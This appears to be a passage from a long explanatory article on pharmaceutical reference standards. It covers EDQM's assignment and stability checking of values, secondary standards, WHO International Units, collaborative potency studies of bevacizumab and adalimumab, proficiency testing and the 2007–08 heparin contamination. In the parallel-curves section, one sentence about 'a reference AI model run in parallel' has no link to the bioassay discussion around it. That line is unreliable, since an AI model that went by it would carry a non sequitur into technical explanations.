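EDQM based these ranges on how much results varied within and between laboratories in the study that set the material's assigned value. The semi-micro range is more than twice as wide as the drying range. An average of 174.0 mg per gram would be acceptable for the semi-micro method but point to a fault with either of the other methods. The ranges are suggestions, and a laboratory may set its own criteria. It can also plot its results over time on a control chart, which may reveal a slow drift before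 any result falls outside the range.

### Most reference standards do not measure quantity

Most of the collection consists of standards for recognising substances or checking separations. In Lodi's 2016 breakdown, 45% of the standards were for identification, 16% for system suitability tests or identifying peaks, and 11% for recognising impurities. The other 28% were for measuring how much of something a sample contained, with 17% for assays and 11% for impurities. These are percentages of the standards available, and don't show how often laboratories use each one.

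Paracetamol CRS, for example, has no assigned content. Laboratories use it to identify paracetamol by its infrared spectrum, and they measure the content by titration. Lodi used this example to question commercial "secondary standards" that are supposedly traceable to the official one. A supplier can show that its paracetamol has the same spectrum as the official material, but it can't trace a stated purity such as 99.8% to a standard that has no official purity.

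## How a reference standard is made, given a value and kept valid

Unlike paracetamol CRS, raltegravir potassium CRS needs an assigned value, because laboratories multiply every assay result by it. If that value were half a percentage point too high, every laboratory that used the batch would report results about half a point too high. The results would still agree, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

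EDQM therefore has to determine the value carefully and check that it stays correct for as long as laboratories use the batch. It tests candidate batches according to the Ph. Eur.'s general chapter 5.12, on reference standards, and ISO 17034, an international standard for producers of reference materials. Chapter 5.12 is for information only and, unlike a monograph, isn't binding. Lodi quotes a definition from both the chapter and ISO that requires a reference material to be homogeneous and stable enough, in the properties that matter, for its intended use. For example, losing half a percent of its content would make a standard unfit for assays, but not for recognising a drug's spectrum.

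### Finding the material

A new reference standard usually starts with a monograph. When the experts write a test that needs a comparison material, EDQM has to find a batch of it, preferably well before the test becomes binding. Users have wanted this to happen sooner. *EDQM Releases 2014 Annual Report* (Haigney, 2015) says that a workshop at EDQM's 50th-anniversary conference in 2014 recommended, among other things, making reference standards available earlier.

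EDQM encourages manufacturers to donate the material. A company that makes a drug by the tonne can easily spare enough to fill several thousand vials. Impurities are harder to obtain because manufacturers try not to make them, and they may have to be synthesised specially. EDQM's laboratory tests donated material independently, so the donor doesn't decide its value as a standard. The laboratory first confirms that the molecule has the right structure. If the standard is for an assay, it then measures how much of the powder consists of that molecule.

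### Calculating the content by mass balance

A laboratory can measure a drug's purity by comparing it with a sample of known purity, but a new drug may have no such sample. In that case, EDQM usually uses a mass balance. The laboratory measures everything in the powder that isn't the drug and takes the remainder to be the drug.

It measures the water, the solvents left over from manufacture and the inorganic residue, such as salts that remain as ash after burning. It measures the organic impurities by chromatography, as a percentage of all the organic material that the detector sees. The content is then

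content = (100 − water − solvents − inorganic residue) × (100 − organic impurities) / 100

For a powder with 0.30% water, 0.05% solvents, 0.05% inorganic residue and 0.40% organic impurities (invented figures), this gives

(100 − 0.40) × (100 − 0.40) / 100 = 99.2%

The detector doesn't respond to water or ash, so the 0.40% of organic impurities is a share of the remaining 99.60% rather than of the whole powder. This is why the formula multiplies the two brackets. For a powder this pure, subtraction would give the same answer to one decimal place. With 10% water and 5% organic impurities, the formula would give 85.5% and subtraction 85.0%.

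A mass balance can be very precise because the laboratory measures only small quantities. If each of the four figures in the example has an uncertainty of a fifth of its value, the organic impurities contribute the most, 0.08 percentage points, and the combined uncertainty is about 0.1 points. A direct assay of the drug would have to be accurate to 0.1% to match this, and preparing the two solutions for an ordinary assay already introduces an uncertainty of about 0.6%.

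The method's weakness is that it counts anything the laboratory fails to detect as drug. If the powder also contained 0.5% of an impurity that didn't absorb ultraviolet light, a laboratory using an ultraviolet detector would still calculate 99.2%, when the true figure was about 98.7%. Repeating the tests wouldn't help, but a second technique that works on a different principle might. Some commercial suppliers advertise one. LGC, for example, which sells reference materials to pharmaceutical laboratories, says it verifies its assay values with an independent technique.

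The calculated content applies to the powder as it is in the vial, including its water, so a user can weigh it without drying it first, unless the leaflet gives other instructions. The value is correct only if the powder hasn't changed. If the powder in an opened vial absorbed another 0.5% of water, its content would fall from 99.2% to 98.7%. Leveau (2019), in *European Pharmacopoeia Reference Standards*, told users to weigh the material immediately after opening the vial, because EDQM doesn't guarantee it for later use.

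### When other laboratories take part

For some standards, EDQM also asks other laboratories to test the candidate material under a common protocol, in what is called a collaborative study. Of the 55 assay standards it established in 2014, 27 needed one. According to EDQM's later guide to the uses of reference standards, a mass balance is usually based on data from such a study. In 2023, EDQM had 27 official medicines control laboratories from 22 countries enrolled in studies to establish reference standards.

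Other laboratories help assign the value so that it does not depend on one laboratory's methods. Suppose that laboratories' estimates of the content typically differ from the true value by 0.12 points because of small faults in how they measure water and impurities. If a single laboratory set the value, its full error would affect every assay that used the batch. Averaging six laboratories' estimates would reduce the typical error to about 0.05 points if their faults were independent. But if all six used the same kind of detector and it missed the same impurity, they would agree on a value that was too high.

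EDQM's laboratory then writes an establishment report, and the Commission decides whether to adopt the standard. It adopted 235 on this basis in 2023.

### Filling the vials

The assigned value comes from tests on a few samples but applies to every vial, so the vials must be nearly identical. A producer can check this by testing several vials more than once each. Some of the variation between the vials' averages comes from the test itself, and a simple calculation removes it:

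s_vial² = (variance of the vial averages) − (variance of repeat tests) / n

Here n is the number of tests on each vial, and s_vial is the standard deviation of the real differences between vials. If the laboratory tests each vial twice, the vial averages have a variance of 0.010 and repeat tests have a variance of 0.012, then s_vial² is 0.010 − 0.012/2 = 0.004, and s_vial is about 0.06 percentage points. For an assay standard, that would add little to the analyst's own errors.

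For some standards, the amount in each vial also matters. Users of freeze-dried biological materials often dissolve the whole contents, so an overfilled vial makes a stronger solution. NIBSC, a British laboratory that produces biological standards for the World Health Organization (WHO), reports how accurately it filled vials of one antibody preparation in *Anti-A and Anti-B in IVIG* (2025). The vials received an average of 0.5155 g of solution, with a relative standard deviation of 0.33%, or about 1.7 mg. That is more than accurate enough, because laboratories use the preparation in a test that measures strength only in twofold steps.

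Analysts can also mistake the total weight of freeze-dried material in a vial for the amount of the substance itself. The label gives the total weight, including any inactive ingredients, for customs purposes, while the leaflet gives the amount of the substance. For a hypothetical vial holding 10 mg of powder, of which only 2 mg is the substance, an analyst who used the weight on the label would overstate the amount of the substance by a factor of five.

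### Why assay standards have no stated uncertainty

EDQM gives the assigned value in the leaflet but not its uncertainty, which is unusual for a material used to make measurements. Under ISO's definition, a *certified* reference material must come with a certificate that gives the value, its uncertainty and a statement of traceability. EDQM doesn't issue certificates of analysis for its reference standards, because the leaflet contains everything needed for the official tests.

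Lodi justifies this, citing two ISO guides, on the grounds that the uncertainty is negligible compared with the limits of the assay the standard is for. The figures above can be used to test this claim. The table assumes that preparing the solutions gives each laboratory's result an uncertainty of 0.6%, and shows how the total uncertainty changes with the uncertainty of the assigned value.

| Uncertainty of the assigned value | Total for one laboratory's result | Total for the average of four laboratories |
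|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60% | 0.30% |
| 0.1% | 0.61% | 0.32% |
| 0.3% | 0.67% | 0.42% |

Lodi's argument holds for a single result and a good mass balance. An uncertainty of 0.1% adds almost nothing to the total uncertainty and is small compared with the 2% allowance above 100% in many chromatographic assays. Chapter 5.12 also lets laboratories use some assay standards for finished medicines if they meet certain criteria (EDQM, 2019), and the uncertainty matters even less for these medicines because their limits are usually wider. It also could not change an official verdict, because the General Notices forbid laboratories to add a tolerance to the limits.

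The argument is weaker when several laboratories combine their results. The laboratories' own errors partly cancel out, but any error in the assigned value affects all their results. An assigned value with an uncertainty of 0.3% adds as much uncertainty to the average of four laboratories as all their solutions do.

The lack of a published uncertainty can also confuse manufacturers when EDQM replaces a batch. If the old and new assigned values each have an uncertainty of 0.1 points, the difference between their errors has a standard deviation of about 0.14 points. A manufacturer that plots its assay results over time could see a small jump when it switches to the new batch, and might look for a fault in its process. With a published uncertainty, it could work out how large a jump to expect.

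EDQM would probably lose little by publishing the uncertainty, since it must have some estimate of it to call it negligible. Users could then judge for themselves whether it is negligible, which is difficult now, especially as EDQM doesn't share its stability data either. LGC states an uncertainty for its commercial materials, so a laboratory can get more information about uncertainty with an unofficial material than with the official one.

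### Checking that the value stays true

Most chemicals change slowly, even in a sealed vial in a freezer. If an assay standard's true content fell from 99.2% to 98.2% and laboratories kept using the old value, their results would be about one percentage point too high. Some batches with too little drug would pass, and a second laboratory using the same standard would confirm the wrong result.

EDQM tries to prevent this by retesting each standard every 12 to 60 months. The interval depends on how the standard is used, prepared and stored, and on how stable EDQM expects it to be. In an invented example, EDQM could accept a loss of 0.2 points from an assay standard. A substance that lost 0.04 points a year could then go five years between tests, while one that lost 0.2 points a year would need a test every year.

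The retest covers only properties that might change, such as water content and purity. EDQM chooses from the methods it used to establish the standard, so it can compare the new results with the old ones. It also decides beforehand how much change it will accept for each use. In one of Leveau's examples, all the impurities in a mixture used for recognising impurity peaks were still visible at the second retest, but two of them, I and J, showed a trend. The mixture was still suitable, but EDQM decided to start preparing a replacement before it stopped working.

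In the other, more serious example, EDQM found that a standard had broken down badly, both in the vials and in the reserve bulk powder. Reference standards don't have to be especially pure, and this one had an assigned content of 93.2%. That value was no longer reliable, so EDQM suspended distribution and replaced the batch. If such a problem affects vials that laboratories already have, EDQM warns those who ordered the standard. EDQM has no authorised distributors, and a laboratory that bought its vial from a reseller may not get the warning directly.

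ISO 17034 requires producers to assess stability during transport as well as storage, by experiment if necessary. For selected standards, EDQM keeps vials at different temperatures for different lengths of time. The laboratory can use an isochronous design, in which it tests all the vials together at the end so that month-to-month changes in the instrument aren't mistaken for changes in the material. The results help EDQM choose storage conditions, retest intervals and batch sizes. They also help explain why it can ship some standards at room temperature even though it stores them at 5 °C or −20 °C.

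### Batch validity statements instead of expiry dates

EDQM publishes a validity statement online for each batch, which shows whether the batch is official on the day the user looks it up. The laboratory prints the statement on the day of the analysis and attaches a peel-off label from the vial, as evidence that it used a valid standard. EDQM doesn't print an expiry date on its vials because any date it chose when filling them would be a prediction, and users might throw away good material or trust material that had degraded early.

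When a new batch replaces an old one, both can be valid for a while. In Leveau's example, batch 5 of codeine impurity A CRS was already official, but laboratories could keep using batch 4 until 31 October 2019. The overlap gives laboratories time to finish their old vials, although one with a large stock may still have to throw some away. EDQM therefore advises users to buy only what they need and to use it soon.

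The system depends on users checking the website each time. A laboratory that forgets to print the statement can't add it to its records later, because EDQM doesn't supply old ones. It would then have difficulty proving to an inspector that the standard it used was valid, even if it was.

### Secondary standards and empty claims of traceability

Official standards come in small quantities and can be expensive. EDQM's *7 new Ph. Eur. reference standard and 19 replacement batches released* (2024) lists 15 mg of californidine perchlorate, a plant compound, at €300. Ten milligrams of an impurity of the diabetes drug dapagliflozin cost €100. A factory using 50 mg of an assay standard on each of 250 working days would need 12.5 g a year. *How are Reference Standards used in the Pharmaceutical Industry?* explains that companies often do such routine work with cheaper secondary standards, which they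 make themselves or take from production batches.

A company calibrates its secondary standard by assaying it against the official standard, as it would an ordinary sample. The value it assigns therefore carries the official standard's error as well as the error of the comparison. If each comparison has an uncertainty of 0.6% and the company averages six independent ones, the average has an uncertainty of about 0.25%. If the official standard has an uncertainty of 0.1%, the combined uncertainty is about 0.27%. Every routine result measured against the secondary standard shares the error in its assigned value until the company calibrates it again.

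Under chapter 5.12, a secondary standard needs less testing than an official one, but it must have the same relevant properties. The user is responsible for showing that it is suitable and for maintaining its link to the official standard. Merck's *Pharmaceutical Secondary Standards Certificate of Analysis Tracking* says that the company has to requalify a secondary standard and update its certificate when the official batch changes. WHO (2007) gives similar guidance to authorities that establish their own secondary standards, including tests in several laboratories to assign the content, a retesting programme and a period of use.

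A claim that one material is traceable to another has to specify the property it covers. A supplier's paracetamol can be traceable to paracetamol CRS for its identity but not for its purity. EDQM tells users not to assume anything about the purity of a standard without an assigned value. The one general exception is impurity standards used to measure how much of an impurity a sample contains. Users can treat these as 100% pure unless the leaflet gives another value.

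A purity on the supplier's certificate could still be correct. The supplier might have determined it by its own mass balance, or by quantitative NMR, which compares the drug's signal with that of a different substance of known purity. Sigma-Aldrich's *Analytical Reference Materials for Pharmaceutical QC* advertises traceability to official pharmacopoeia batches, where available, and separately to the international system of units by these methods. For paracetamol, only traceability to the international system of units could support a stated purity, so the buyer would need to examine the supplier's measurements rather than rely on the name of the official standard.

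### Replacing batches and running out

EDQM spends much of its effort replacing existing standards. The January 2026 figures, 17 replacement batches and 3 new standards, were not unusual. EDQM (2026) reported 10 replacements and 3 new standards for February, and EDQM (2024) reported 24 and 6 for October 2024. Across these months and March, September and December 2024, there were 102 replacement batches and 29 new standards, so 78% were replacements. Replacements were also the majority in 2014, when the Commission adopted 172 replacement batches and 76 batches of new standards, according to Haigney.

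If those six months are typical, EDQM replaces about 200 batches a year in a collection of 3,171 standards. At that rate, an average batch would last about 15 years, though popular or unstable ones must run out much sooner. A larger batch would need replacing less often, but only if the substance stayed stable until the batch sold out.

EDQM can also make a batch last longer by restricting what laboratories use it for. Erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates the production of red blood cells, once had a single Ph. Eur. standard for both biological and physico-chemical tests. EDQM had calibrated the third batch of this standard in live animals in 2006, and every replacement would need more animals. *Establishment of the Ph. Eur. erythropoietin chemical reference substance batch 1* (2015) describes a separate standard for the physico-chemical tests alone, so that laboratories no longer had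 to use up the animal-calibrated material on tests that didn't need it. The Commission adopted a replacement batch of the newer standard in 2023.

Planning doesn't always prevent a shortage. In spring 2024, EDQM's *Newsroom* (2024) reported that stocks of the negative control for an immunoglobulin test had run down too early. Immunoglobulin is a medicine made from antibodies in donated blood plasma, and it can contain antibodies against blood groups A and B, which may destroy a patient's red blood cells. To measure these antibodies, a laboratory mixes increasingly dilute samples of the medicine with red cells and finds the dilution at which the cells stop clumping together. The negative control helps to show that the test isn't giving false positives.

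EDQM responded by revising the quota for the control and specifying who would receive it, including manufacturers of plasma-derived medicines. A quota can keep essential testing going, but it leaves less material for training staff or developing new methods. This case wasn't unique, since EDQM's monthly newsletter regularly covers distribution quotas. If a standard ran out completely, the monograph would still be binding, but laboratories could no longer carry out the official test as written. An authority might accept another method for routine work, but there would be no official material for settling a dispute.

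By November 2025, NIBSC was offering a set of WHO controls for the same test, including a negative control. EDQM, NIBSC and the French medicines agency organised the study that validated them. A European company made the limit preparation in the set by adding antibodies to immunoglobulin, and five laboratories confirmed its strength before freeze-drying. These controls give laboratories another source of material, but they can't replace the Ph. Eur.'s own reference standards in arbitration.

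## How much a common reference standard reduces disagreement between laboratories

Laboratories can't assign a value to diphtheria antitoxin by mass balance, as they would for a chemical drug, because the weight of a dose doesn't show how well it works. *International Biological Reference Preparations for Epidemic Infectious Diseases* (Rampling, Page and Horby, 2019) describes how horses in France yielded effective antitoxin, but an early attempt to repeat this in England gave a product that didn't work, which people blamed on weak serum. Ehrlich's standard serum let producers detect weak batches. If 2 mL of a new batch neutralises as much toxin as 1 mL of the standard, the batch is half as strong.

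In the 1920s, Henry Dale applied the idea to insulin and other products, and the League of Nations began to supply international standards. WHO took over this work in the 1940s, and its Expert Committee on Biological Standardization still adopts the standards. Horse antitoxin is also still in use, and in March 2024 the committee received a paper on a reference reagent for it (WHO, *ECBS 2024 documents*, 2024).

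### International Units

A WHO International Standard for a biological medicine is usually a freeze-dried preparation in sealed glass ampoules, and the committee assigns each ampoule a number of International Units (IU). One such medicine is bevacizumab, an antibody that treats several cancers by blocking VEGF, a protein that makes blood vessels grow. *The First WHO International Standard for Harmonizing the Biological Activity of Bevacizumab* (Jia, Harikumar and colleagues, 2021) reports that an ampoule contains 1,000 IU of VEGF-neutralising activity and 1,000 IU of VEGF-binding activity. One IU of neutralising activity is therefore a thousandth of the neutralising activity in one ampoule. It can't be converted into an IU of binding activity or of insulin.

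WHO can stop using International Units (IU) for a substance once chemists understand it well enough. Coxon and colleagues point out that vitamins and antibiotics originally had values in IU, but laboratories could measure them by weight once their chemistry was fully known. Antibodies, however, are much larger molecules that living cells make in slightly different forms, and small differences can change how strongly they act.

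WHO standards are the primary standards, and regional authorities calibrate their own secondary standards against them. A Ph. Eur. biological reference preparation (BRP) is normally a secondary standard, so an in-house standard calibrated against it is traceable to the WHO standard. Only three centres, in Britain, the United States and Germany, produce and hold the WHO standards. Rampling and colleagues say that a new one usually takes two to three years. The WHO committee endorsed work on standards for bevacizumab's group of medicines in October 2016, but the bevacizumab standard took until October 2020, when the medicine had been on the European market for 15 years.

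### Relative potency and parallel curves

To measure a medicine's potency, a laboratory compares the doses of sample and standard that have the same effect:

relative potency = dose of standard / dose of sample

Suppose laboratory A needs 10 ng of the sample and 9 ng of the standard to halve the growth of its cells. Laboratory B has less sensitive cells and needs 20 ng and 18 ng. Their raw figures differ twofold, but both laboratories report a relative potency of 0.90.

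In the bevacizumab study, six laboratories used the same kind of cells and the same amount of VEGF, but their tests still differed in sensitivity. For the same material, the dose that gave half the maximum effect typically differed from the average by a factor of about two. That dose averaged 132 ng for the preparation that became the WHO standard and 153 ng for the commercial product Avastin, so Avastin's potency relative to that preparation was 132/153, or 0.86. Twelve laboratories that compared the two directly in this kind of cell also reported an average of 0.86.

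The calculation gives a single answer only if the two dose-response curves are parallel. A dose-response curve plots the effect against the logarithm of the dose, and for many biological tests it is S-shaped. Both WHO studies in this section used the formula

y = α − δ / (1 + 10^(β(log₁₀ x − log₁₀ γ)))

where y is the response, x the dose, α the upper plateau, δ the distance between the plateaus, β the steepness and γ the dose that gives half the maximum effect. If the sample and the standard have the same α, δ and β, one curve is simply the other shifted sideways. The shift is the same at every height and equals the logarithm of the relative potency.

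If the two curves differ in steepness, there is no single relative potency. Suppose γ is 10 ng for the sample and 9 ng for the standard, but β is 1 for the sample and 2 for the standard. At half the maximum effect, the relative potency is 0.90. At a fifth of the maximum, the doses are 2.5 ng of sample and 4.5 ng of standard, so the relative potency is 1.80. At four fifths, the doses are 40 ng and 18 ng, so it is 0.45. The laboratory could get almost any answer by choosing where to compare the curves. Curves like these suggest that the sample isn't just a weaker or stronger solution of the same substance, so the standard is unsuitable for it. A reference AI model run in parallel with the model under test would have to meet a similar condition.

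Measured curves are never exactly parallel, so the organisers of the bevacizumab study had to decide how much difference to accept. They sent each laboratory the same material under two codes, A and C, and calculated how much the resulting curves differed. They set the limits for each parameter wide enough to include 95% of these differences. In the tests on cells, one curve could be up to 1.55 times as steep as the other, so the example above, with a ratio of 2, would have failed. This limit is generous because the tests were noisy.

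### How to measure the disagreement

Potencies are ratios, so a result twice the true value is as far out as a result half the true value. Ordinary standard deviations don't treat them equally, but logarithms do. Both studies therefore report the spread between laboratories as a geometric coefficient of variation:

GCV = (10^s − 1) × 100%

where s is the standard deviation of the log₁₀ potencies. If s is 0.05, the GCV is 12%, and a typical laboratory's result is too high or too low by a factor of about 1.12. If s is 0.30, the GCV is 100% and the typical factor is 2.

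### Bevacizumab: large differences between in-house standards

The bevacizumab study had 25 participants in 11 countries, including 14 manufacturers and seven control laboratories. They used their own methods. Some measured how well the antibody stopped VEGF from making human umbilical vein cells multiply. Others used engineered cell lines that give a signal, usually light, when VEGF reaches them. Others used no cells and measured how strongly the antibody bound to VEGF.

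Each laboratory tested the samples alongside the future WHO standard and its in-house standard, if it had one. The organisers could therefore calculate a sample's potency against both standards from the same experiments. Sample B was Avastin. Sample D, which only some laboratories received, was the same material as the WHO standard, with about 20% less in each ampoule.

Across all the tests of VEGF neutralisation, the GCV for sample B was 28.0% with in-house standards and 11.4% with the common standard. The table shows the results by type of test, with the number of sets of results in brackets.

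| Test | Sample B, in-house standards | Sample B, common standard | Sample D, in-house standards | Sample D, common standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbilical vein cells | 39.1% (9) | 13.6% (12) | 38.6% (8) | 9.9% (10) |
| Engineered cells | 16.9% (10) | 9.4% (13) | 9.4% (4) | 16.2% (7) |
| Binding to VEGF | 9.6% (11) | 6.3% (12) | 11.8% (8) | 5.2% (8) |

The common standard reduced disagreement in five of the six comparisons. Disagreement increased for sample D in engineered cells, but that comparison had four sets of results without the common standard and seven with it, so the three additional sets may explain the increase. Differences in which results were included could also have exaggerated the improvements. For sample B in umbilical vein cells, however, the published averages for the nine laboratories that used both standards give a GCV of about 13% with the common standard, so the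 reduction from 39% is not due to a change in which laboratories were included.

Laboratory 23 had one of the largest discrepancies. It tested sample B twelve times in umbilical vein cells and reported an average potency of 1.64 against its own standard, compared with an average of 0.96 across all laboratories. Its repeats agreed well, with a GCV of 9%, but its in-house standard was about half as strong as the WHO material. Against the WHO standard, the same experiments gave 0.81, close to the overall average of 0.86.

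In the binding test, laboratory 19 reported 2.44 against its own standard and 0.85 against the common one. Jia and colleagues excluded the first figure as an outlier when they calculated the GCV of 9.6%. Including it would raise that GCV to about 34%, so the table understates how much the common standard helped in this test. An authority can't simply discard a result like this when a manufacturer submits it for a real batch.

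Each manufacturer makes its in-house standard from its own product, to check that new batches match earlier ones. A standard can do this well even if it is twice as strong as a competitor's, but the difference causes problems when somebody compares results from different companies.

Other biological medicines show the same pattern. Slides published by GaBI Journal describe a study of factor XI, a protein that helps blood clot. The GCV was 7.7% when laboratories measured one plasma sample against their own pools of normal plasma, and 3.1% when they measured it against the International Standard.

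### Adalimumab: no improvement in blood tests

Adalimumab is an antibody that treats rheumatoid arthritis and Crohn's disease by neutralising TNF, a protein that drives inflammation. *The First WHO International Standard for Adalimumab* (Wadhwa, Bird and colleagues, 2021) reports a potency study with 26 participants, including EDQM, in 13 countries. In tests of how well the antibody neutralised TNF, the common standard reduced the geometric coefficient of variation (GCV) between laboratories for sample B from 17.3% to 6.4%. In binding tests, it fell from 16.0% to 7.4%. Four laboratories measured how well the antibody helped blood proteins to destroy target cells, and their GCV fell from 27.6% to 10.3%.

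A separate study looked at blood tests for adalimumab, which doctors can use to decide whether to change a patient's dose. Sixteen participants in eight countries received 24 samples of human serum, most of them with known amounts of the drug added. The participants included two hospital laboratories, four clinical diagnostic centres and six companies that make the test kits. All the participants calculated the drug levels using both their usual standards and the WHO material.

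The common standard made almost no difference. Across the samples, the median GCV was 15.40% with the usual standards and 15.36% with the common one. For one sample containing 12 µg/mL, results ranged from 7.75 to 14.9 µg/mL with the usual standards and from 9.06 to 15.2 µg/mL with the common one.

Differences of this size could affect treatment. Levels of 5 to 8 µg/mL just before the next dose are thought to be enough in rheumatoid arthritis, and higher levels bring no further benefit. With the usual standards, one laboratory's result for this sample would suggest that the dose was about right, and another's that it was too high.

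The standard made little difference because these laboratories were already using nearly the same one. All the kit and in-house standards were dilutions of Humira, the original brand of adalimumab. Replacing them with the WHO material mostly moved everyone's results in the same direction. For samples with 2 µg/mL of the drug, for example, the average result rose from about 2.0 to about 2.3 µg/mL, which was less accurate. If every laboratory's result rises by the same percentage, the GCV doesn't change.

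The remaining disagreement came from the methods and the people using them. The kits captured and detected the antibody in different ways, and some gave consistently high or low results. Laboratories could also get different results with the same kit. One manufacturer reported higher levels with its own kit than did two laboratories that had bought it. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that differences between batches of the kit's standard, or between analysts, may explain such discrepancies.

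### The Biological Standardisation Programme

EDQM's Biological Standardisation Programme runs the collaborative studies that establish biological reference preparations (BRPs), and it also evaluates methods. One of its projects examined whether a laboratory test called BINACLE could detect tetanus toxin in the material used to make vaccines (EDQM, 2025).

The programme's study BSP164 was on golimumab, another antibody against TNF. According to EDQM's *Online publication on study for establishment of new Golimumab BRP* (2025), this joint study established both the first WHO International Standard and the first batch of the BRP. In a joint study, laboratories need to be recruited only once, and the BRP gets its value directly from the main study rather than through a later comparison, which would add its own error.

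NIBSC's *WHO International Standard Golimumab* (2024) reports that 16 laboratories in 11 countries tested the material's biological activity, and eight laboratories in six countries tested its use in measuring drug levels in blood. Each ampoule has an assigned value of 500 IU for each of four activities: neutralising TNF, binding to TNF, binding to a receptor on immune cells, and helping those cells to kill their targets. Separate values are necessary because two manufacturers' products may neutralise TNF equally well but differ in how well they help immune cells to kill their targets. When the standard runs out, its replacement may also have a different balance of activities, and WHO can assign it a new value for each one.

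According to the leaflet, the neutralising activity may vary with the type of test. A laboratory therefore has to work out how the IU relates to its own standard in the test it uses. Two laboratories with identical ampoules may still disagree if they use different cells.

The Ph. Eur. can reduce this problem because a monograph can specify the test as well as the standard. The study that established the BRP for infliximab, also an antibody against TNF, took this approach. Although 26 laboratories tested the material with various methods, *Collaborative study for the establishment of Infliximab Biological Reference Preparation Batch 1* (Wadhwa, Rigsby and Behr-Gross, 2020) based the Ph. Eur. analysis on nine laboratories that used the same cell-line method.

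The adalimumab results suggest how much the choice of method matters. With the common standard, the GCV for sample B was 6.4% across all the neutralisation tests. It was 4.3% for the 15 sets of results from tests on the mouse cell line L929, and 10.1% for the seven sets from tests on another mouse line, WEHI. Requiring everyone to use WEHI cells would probably have increased the disagreement, so a shared method reduces disagreement only if the experts choose a reliable one.

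The golimumab BRP is for use with the monograph on golimumab concentrated solution, which manufacturers turn into the finished medicine. A monograph on the finished injection has applied since 1 April 2026. It is the Ph. Eur.'s first for an individual antibody medicine, according to GaBI Online's *European Pharmacopoeia publishes first individual product monoclonal antibody monograph* (2026). EDQM explains that a company making a biosimilar, a close copy of a biological medicine, has to prove the similarity by comparing its product with the original medicine, not with the BRP.

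### Proficiency testing

Some laboratories in the bevacizumab study got poor results even with the common standard. Samples A and C were the same material, so their relative potency should have been 1.00. One set of results, labelled 25b, averaged 0.77 in umbilical vein cells. Its six assays agreed to within about 3%, so the laboratory would have had no reason to doubt the answer if it hadn't known the samples were identical. Laboratory 4's average was close to correct, at 1.01, but its individual assays varied widely, with a GCV of 124%. Its GCV was 10% in engineered cells, so it could measure potency well with a different method.

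The organisers excluded both sets of results from umbilical vein cells when they calculated the overall GCVs. These GCVs therefore show how much a common standard helps laboratories that have already passed a basic check. In routine work, someone has to identify the laboratories that would fail that check.

EDQM does this through its Proficiency Testing Scheme, which is free for members of the OMCL network and open to other laboratories for a fee. To compare each result with the sample's assigned value, organisers commonly use a z-score, as LabRulez's *How can proficiency testing help my laboratory?* explains:

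z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / standard deviation for the assessment

A z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and one of 3 or more in either direction is unsatisfactory and requires action. If the assigned content of a sample is 98.5% and the standard deviation for the assessment is 0.5 percentage points, a laboratory that reports 99.2% has a z-score of 1.4, which is satisfactory. A result of 97.2% scores −2.6, which is a warning, and a result of 96.9% scores −3.2, which is unsatisfactory.

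A single warning isn't strong evidence of a fault. If competent laboratories' results follow a normal distribution with this standard deviation, about 5% will fall outside the satisfactory range by chance. That would be four or five laboratories in a study with 95 participants, the average for EDQM's physico-chemical studies in 2023. The biological studies averaged only 21. EDQM's *A European Scheme Open to the General European OMCLs Network* lists the subjects of the biological studies, including the potency of influenza vaccine and of factor VIII, another clotting protein.

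The meaning of a z-score depends on whether the organiser bases the standard deviation on the accuracy the test needs or on the spread of the participants' results. If it is based on the spread, a laboratory can get a good score because the others did badly. For example, if the participants' results had a standard deviation of 1.0 points instead of 0.5, the laboratory that reported 96.9% would score −1.6 and pass. Using the required accuracy avoids this, but the organiser has to decide beforehand what accuracy to require.

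EDQM's public summary for 2023 gives the subjects and the average number of participants, but not how many laboratories had satisfactory scores. Outsiders therefore can't use it to judge how well the laboratories perform or whether they are improving.

### What the material, the method and competence each contribute

The bevacizumab figures allow a rough estimate of how much disagreement comes from each source. Variances suit this better than GCVs because those of independent sources add up, as in the formula for s_R. For sample B in all the neutralisation tests, the variance of the log₁₀ potencies was about 0.0115 with in-house standards and 0.0022 with the common standard, so the common standard removed about 80% of the variance between laboratories. For adalimumab, it removed about 85%.

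Random scatter explains only about a tenth of the remaining disagreement between laboratories. A typical laboratory's individual assays had a GCV of about 11%, and many laboratories averaged eight or nine of them. Averaging nine would leave a variance of about 0.0002, compared with the remaining 0.0022. The rest came from lasting differences between laboratories.

Some of these differences came from the methods and some from how well the laboratories carried them out. The study can't separate the two, because each laboratory chose its own method. A written method could reduce the differences between methods, and proficiency tests could reveal when a laboratory carries out a method poorly, although the laboratory would then have to find and correct the fault itself.

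Other factors can matter more than a common standard. In the adalimumab blood tests, the laboratories already had equivalent standards, and practically all the remaining disagreement came from methods and competence. An organisation that wants to reduce disagreement should therefore first have several laboratories test the same samples with both their own standards and a common one. If the common standard makes little difference, the organisation would do better to improve the method and training.

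## What happens when an official test misses a fault

If the official tests can't detect a contaminant, laboratories will all pass the contaminated batch, even if they have a common reference standard, a reliable method and well-trained analysts. Their agreement will make the wrong result more convincing. This happened with heparin in 2007 and 2008.

### Contaminated heparin

Heparin stops blood from clotting, and hospitals use it in procedures such as dialysis and heart surgery. Manufacturers extract it from pig intestines, and much of the raw material comes from China. Heparin consists of sugar chains of varying length that carry many sulfate groups, so even a pure sample is a mixture.

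In November 2007, dialysis patients in the United States began to have sudden reactions to heparin, often with low blood pressure, nausea and shortness of breath. *Outbreak of Adverse Reactions Associated with Contaminated Heparin* (Blossom, Kallen and colleagues, 2008) reports 152 reactions in 113 patients in 13 states by the end of January 2008. It compares 21 treatment centres that had reported reactions with 23 that had not. All 21 had used heparin from Baxter, but only one of the 23 had.

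The contaminant was oversulfated chondroitin sulfate. Ordinary chondroitin sulfate is a sugar chain from animal cartilage, and shops sell it cheaply as a joint supplement. Chemically adding sulfate groups makes it resemble heparin. Pig intestines don't contain the oversulfated form, so it can't have been left over from normal production. Investigators suspected fraud but never publicly established who had added it.

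It passed the official tests because it also slows clotting. The assay at the time measured how long a sample delayed clotting in sheep plasma, and the limit had to be fairly wide because heparin is a natural product. Suppose the minimum is 150 units per mg, real heparin has 190 and the contaminant has 40 (invented figures). A mixture with 20% contaminant would have 0.8 × 190 + 0.2 × 40 = 160 units per mg and would pass. Other tests looked for protein, excess water and heavy metals, and the contaminant was none of these.

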